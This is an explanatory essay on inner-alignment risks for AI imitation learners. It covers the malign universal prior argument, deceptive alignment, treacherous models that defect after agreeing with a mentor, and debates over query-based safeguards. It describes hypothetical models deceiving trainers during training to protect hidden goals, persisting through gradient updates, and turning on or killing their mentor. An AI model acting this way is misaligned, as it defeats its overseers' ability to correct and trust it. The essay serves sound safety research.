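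This is a good reply to a prediction of extinction, but it is less reassuring about smaller harms. A competent novelist can describe a fraud that would work, and an imitator with access to email could commit it in character. The reply also holds only if the imitator knows no more than a human author does, which may stop being true if developers later train it with rewards.

### Simulated beings who feed the predictor

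Christiano's 2016 argument is about a predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and weights each by program length, as in AIXI's prior. Researchers call this weighting the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws. If such a universe runs long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it and spread.

These beings might realise that predictors elsewhere give weight to programs like the one they live in. They could then make their universe output the data that a predictor is trying to predict, such as human behaviour on Earth. Their program would gain influence with every correct prediction. Eventually they could insert a deliberate error, an action no person would have taken, timed to lead to the construction of an AI that serves their interests.

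Mark Xu's restatement of this argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, applies it to predicting a single human. If the simplest way to predict that human is to run another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, those inhabitants have a reason to alter their simulation. Cohen and Hutter call the argument the Cartesian Demon, after the deceiver that Descartes imagined as the source of all his observations.

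The beings can't observe Earth, so they have to pick a data stream at random from those that are important and exploitable, and happen to pick ours. The argument therefore depends on how many bits it takes to describe this scenario, compared with an honest explanation of the same data. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10 bits to the description.

In an online exchange with Christiano, Cohen gave a rough estimate, with a range, for each step. Cohen was 50 per cent confident that each estimate would fall within its range after another hour's thought.

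| What the program has to specify | Estimate, in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Their universe has not yet produced any output | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later make a deliberate mistake | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total | 96 | |

The benign alternative to this program searches directly for important data streams and outputs one of them. It contains no beings who could plan a mistake. Cohen estimated that describing such a search takes 30 bits, with a range of 18 to 100. The next table gives the total length of each full description. Only the 30 and the 96 come from Cohen's estimates, and the other figures are invented.

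| Part of the description, in bits | Plain account of our universe | Direct search | Simulated beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics, and where in the universe the data come from | 700 | – | – |
| How to find important data streams | – | 30 | – |
| The beings and what they do | – | – | 96 |
| Which important data stream this one is | – | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 430 | 496 |

The beings' program is 66 bits longer than the direct search, so it has about 10⁻²⁰ times as much weight. The two make the same predictions until the mistake, so no earlier data can change this ratio. At the critical moment, a Bayes mixture would give the mistake a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

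However, the explanation involving the beings is 204 bits shorter than the plain account. Christiano's original case began by observing that it takes many bits to specify where in the universe the data come from, which leaves room for a shorter explanation. Cohen and Hutter call this a mistake, because the beings have to pick out the same place. In the table, the 400 bits for doing so cancel between the beings and the direct search, but not between the beings and the plain account, which doesn't benefit from the data's importance. The rebuttal therefore works only if the direct search is simpler than the beings.

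Christiano disputed that. He thought programs containing beings who try to control predictions might hold more than a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting, which corresponds to less than 30 bits. The beings could write their message in many places at once, such as the highest-energy events in their universe, giant clumps of matter or vast numbers of cameras. A program that looks for patterns someone deliberately made easy to find might also be simpler than one that looks for important data.

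This would combine the first three rows of Cohen's estimates, which add up to 76 bits, into one search. If that search took the same 30 bits as the honest one, the beings' total would be 50 bits and their disadvantage only 20. Christiano added that most of the 15 bits for their decision would also disappear, since the search finds only beings who have already made it. The disadvantage is then 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1. If their search is also 8 bits simpler than the honest one, they win by 3 bits. Cohen's tentative view was that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits, so the estimates don't settle whether the beings would win.

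They also disagreed about what the beings could know and want. Cohen argued that nothing inside a simulated universe shows how its output works, since for every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. Christiano replied that the beings need to guess right in only some of the programs that contain them, and the programs where they guess wrong lose their weight. Cohen also expected 31 out of 32 civilisations that copied a data stream to keep copying it faithfully, because they would believe that a wrong bit would end their simulation. Christiano thought they would not fear this, since nobody really runs all these programs and a predictor would only reason about them.

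Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simplest explanation of an imitator's data, people should believe the same about their own observations. Vanessa Kosoy at first made a similar argument in the discussion under michaelcohen's post. Christiano answered that the simplest program that predicts well need not describe what anyone believes about reality. Kosoy later conceded that an attacker could explain why the AI is in a place worth attacking, which shortens the description of where the data come from. Kosoy proposed a prior that would let every explanation describe that place while adding almost no length. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap.

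Other writers are divided. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so the simulated beings can't use it or simulate anyone who does. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former critic who has moved towards accepting the argument. It suggests, with many reservations, that an attack could exploit an error in the universal prior, which ignores the fact that any predictor of our universe runs on a computer inside it. Limits on computing power make the danger more remote in practice, because a company can't simulate a civilisation for billions of years, although a predictor might still reason about what one would do.

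### Deceptive alignment

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a danger that doesn't depend on another universe. A neural network is a program controlled by many numbers, called parameters. To train an imitator, developers show the network a recorded situation, and it assigns probabilities to the possible actions. A gradient update then changes each parameter slightly, in the direction that makes the action the person took more probable.

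One network that fits the records simulates how a person might behave and outputs the result. Another could fit them equally well but contain a subagent with some unrelated goal. The subagent believes that it is part of a program on Earth, that a wrong prediction in training will change its parameters, and that its outputs after release will affect the world. It passes on accurate predictions during training so that its parameters, and with them its goal, stay the same. After release, it pursues the goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and claim only that it might happen.

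In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, Hubinger explained why training might favour the deceptive network. He compared two planners that differ only in their goals. A planner that behaves well because it shares the designers' objective has to encode that whole objective. A deceptive planner can have almost any goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well during training. If the objective takes 1,000 bits to describe and some arbitrary goal takes 50, the deceptive planner is 950 bits shorter. Critics of a related argument, which counts the possible deceptive goals, object that the count means little unless training is about equally likely to find each of them.

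The comparison is different for an imitator because the deceptive network has to simulate the person to pass as accurate. It therefore contains everything the honest network needs, plus a subagent. Cohen and Hutter also note that the 2019 examples concern reinforcement learning, although Hubinger believes the conclusion applies to machine learning in general. Their two main objections are about the subagent's beliefs and its ability to protect itself.

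A subagent would emerge in an imitator only if it helped with prediction, and it could help without believing that its world continues past the next gradient update. As far as it can tell, the network receives an input, produces an output and ends. It also doesn't need a view about what it is, since existing planning algorithms work out the consequences of actions without identifying themselves with anything in the world.

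This is plausible for a network trained only on driving records. But a network trained on internet text has been given a great deal of information about neural networks, including how developers train them and what happens on release. Hubinger argued in the 2021 discussion that such text would let a model work out what year it is and how strong the controls on it are. The model would still need to connect these facts to its own choices, but a prompt that addresses it as a language model makes much of that connection for it.

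The objection about self-protection is stronger. During training, the subagent is useful only for letting the simulated person's action through, which Cohen and Hutter say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a fixed connection, or with something that improves the predictions. The subagent can't easily prevent this. If it blocks the right answer, the error changes its parameters, and if it approves the answer, it has no other choice it could use to steer an update that may affect billions of parameters.

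Sharing parameters with the simulation wouldn't preserve it for long. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of an image and the artist of an audio recording. If developers stop training it on audio, it gradually loses the ability to name artists as the shared parameters adapt to images.

The weak point is that this may happen slowly. Suppose the subagent's approval passes through a standard S-shaped switch with an input of 20. The switch is then so firmly on that a small change in its input changes its output by only about two-billionths as much, so gradient updates will hardly change the parameters behind it. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, but if it shrinks them by 0.01 per cent, a parameter that training does nothing to maintain takes about 6,900 updates to halve. A subagent that formed late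 enough might therefore last until release.

Cohen and Hutter say that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. They are more confident in arguments that apply to any design. An agent that keeps learning from a mentor throughout its history also has no release after which its parameters can no longer change. A deceptive subagent would then have no obvious moment to wait for, though it might need only a single harmful action.

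### One treacherous model

The imitator that asks for help is meant to be safe even if some of its models are treacherous. A treacherous model predicts the mentor correctly until a chosen moment and then predicts something harmful. A 2021 post by michaelcohen claimed that the method limits what such models can do.

Suppose the driver has two models of the mentor, which have agreed for 499 days. The treacherous model is simpler and has a weight of 0.99, while the true model has a weight of 0.01. On day 500, the treacherous model predicts that the mentor will drive into the river, and the true model predicts that he will stay on the road. A driver who sampled from the Bayes mixture would drive into the river with probability 0.99.

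With α = 0.001, both models are in the top set. For each action, the lower of the two models' probabilities is zero, so the driver is certain to ask. The mentor stays on the road, and the treacherous model's weight falls to zero. With α = 0.05, the true model would be outside the top set, and the driver would go into the river without asking.

A treacherous model could deviate less. Suppose that from day 500 on, it predicts the river with probability 0.1 each day. The true model gives the river zero probability, so the driver still never goes there alone. The driver asks the mentor on one day in ten, and each answer multiplies the treacherous model's relative weight by 0.9. Pushing that model out of the top set takes about 110 answers, or 1,100 days.

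Koen Holtman described what could happen if α is too high and the treacherous models kill the mentor at the first opportunity. The imitator may ask for help afterwards, but the dead mentor does nothing, so models that predict further action lose their weight. The imitator concludes that the mentor had always intended to be killed, and stops acting.

### Many treacherous models

The number of queries depends much more on how many treacherous models there are and when they turn than on their combined weight. In the table, that weight is always 1,000 times the true model's, and α is 0.0005, which is low enough to keep every model in the top set at first. Each treacherous model turns once, with certainty.

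| Treacherous models | When they turn | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On one day | 1 |
| 1,000 of equal weight | All on the same day | 1 |
| 1,000 of equal weight | Each on a different day | 1,000 |

In the last case, if the queries come in a row, a driver who makes one such decision a day has to ask every day for almost three years. If the models' turns are spread over a million decisions, the driver asks about once every 1,000 decisions. In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, Cohen said the long-run share of steps with a query matters more than the total.

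Christiano's earlier ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ could come from a small difference in program length. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised if the true model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. There would then be about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models at least as simple as the true one, since each treacherous program could include up to 100 bits of arbitrary padding. An imitator that made a million decisions a second, and met a new treacherous model at each one, would have to ask its mentor about every decision for about 40 million billion years.

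Cohen thought the difference was more likely to favour the true model, because a treacherous model has to predict what the mentor would do and also determine when to betray. The part that predicts the mentor should therefore be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. A treacherous model might similarly contain a reasoner that derives a long description of the mentor from a shorter one.

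Christiano added that if Cohen's argument worked, designers could just use the simplest model and wouldn't need the imitator to ask for help. Cohen agreed, called it the more likely possibility, and described the work on inner alignment as insurance against being wrong.

They also disagreed about whether models would spread out their treacherous turns. Christiano imagined two billion competent models and designers willing to answer only a billion queries. He argued that some of the two billion best opportunities for harm must have at most a one-half chance of a query, and that a competent model would find one of them.

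Cohen replied that disagreement triggers a query, so a treacherous model that turns while the true model is still in the top set causes the query that defeats it. Turning early would wear down the mentor's patience, but only later models would benefit, so each has an incentive to let the others turn first. This reply works as long as the mentor answers every query. It doesn't solve Christiano's problem if the designers eventually ration the mentor's time or raise α to reduce the demands on it.

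Hubinger thought that deceptive models might coordinate by all imitating the mentor until the true model had dropped out. With a low enough α this is unlikely, because a model can't lower the true model's relative weight by copying its predictions. Another commenter suggested that a treacherous model might sacrifice itself if it would rather another model won than the experiment ended. Cohen expected few models to have such preferences, since a world arranged to serve another model's random goal would usually be almost worthless to them.

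Christiano also worried about frequent queries because many cautious systems might stop to ask at the same time, perhaps in an emergency when nobody could answer them all. Asking is a safe default only if the systems can safely do nothing while they wait for an answer.

### Trained networks and ideal Bayesians

Hubinger first objected that michaelcohen's post had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away", because nobody can guarantee that a trained network reasons like a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating in this construction corresponds to the training process, which selects among models that may themselves be treacherous. Hubinger accepted the correction and became much more enthusiastic about the work. Kosoy added that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it for them is real progress.

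The remaining disagreement was about how developers train networks. Gradient descent improves one network step by step. Hubinger compared the result to the single most probable model, found without keeping track of the others. If that model is treacherous, a true model elsewhere in the class doesn't help, because nothing compares the two. Hubinger expected developers to prefer such a local search even with unlimited computing power, since it makes better use of whatever power they have. Christiano similarly expected efficient systems to run one hypothesis most of the time, so keeping many more available could multiply the computing resources they need.

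Kosoy was more optimistic that researchers could find the other plausible models. They could train networks from different random starting points or add noise to the search. For any given prediction, they could train a network to make the opposite prediction and see how much harder that was. Hubinger shared Mikulik's doubt about different starting points, expecting large networks trained the same way to behave too much alike.

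Kosoy also proposed training a predictor to detect its own uncertainty. It would be trained in many artificial worlds, with a reward for correct predictions, a penalty for confident mistakes, and neither reward nor penalty for asking. If it made no mistakes in n worlds, its chance of a mistake in a new world from the same source would be roughly 1/n at most. Getting that chance below one in a million would therefore take about a million worlds, which would require a lot of computation but is not impossible.

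Hubinger objected that a deceptive model could wait for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Kosoy replied that a model trained only in artificial worlds couldn't tell them from the real one if the real world came from the same distribution. Hubinger agreed that this followed, but questioned whether the assumption would ever hold in practice. He argued that a competitive system would need real data, and that it could tell which world it was in from any substantial amount of internet text.
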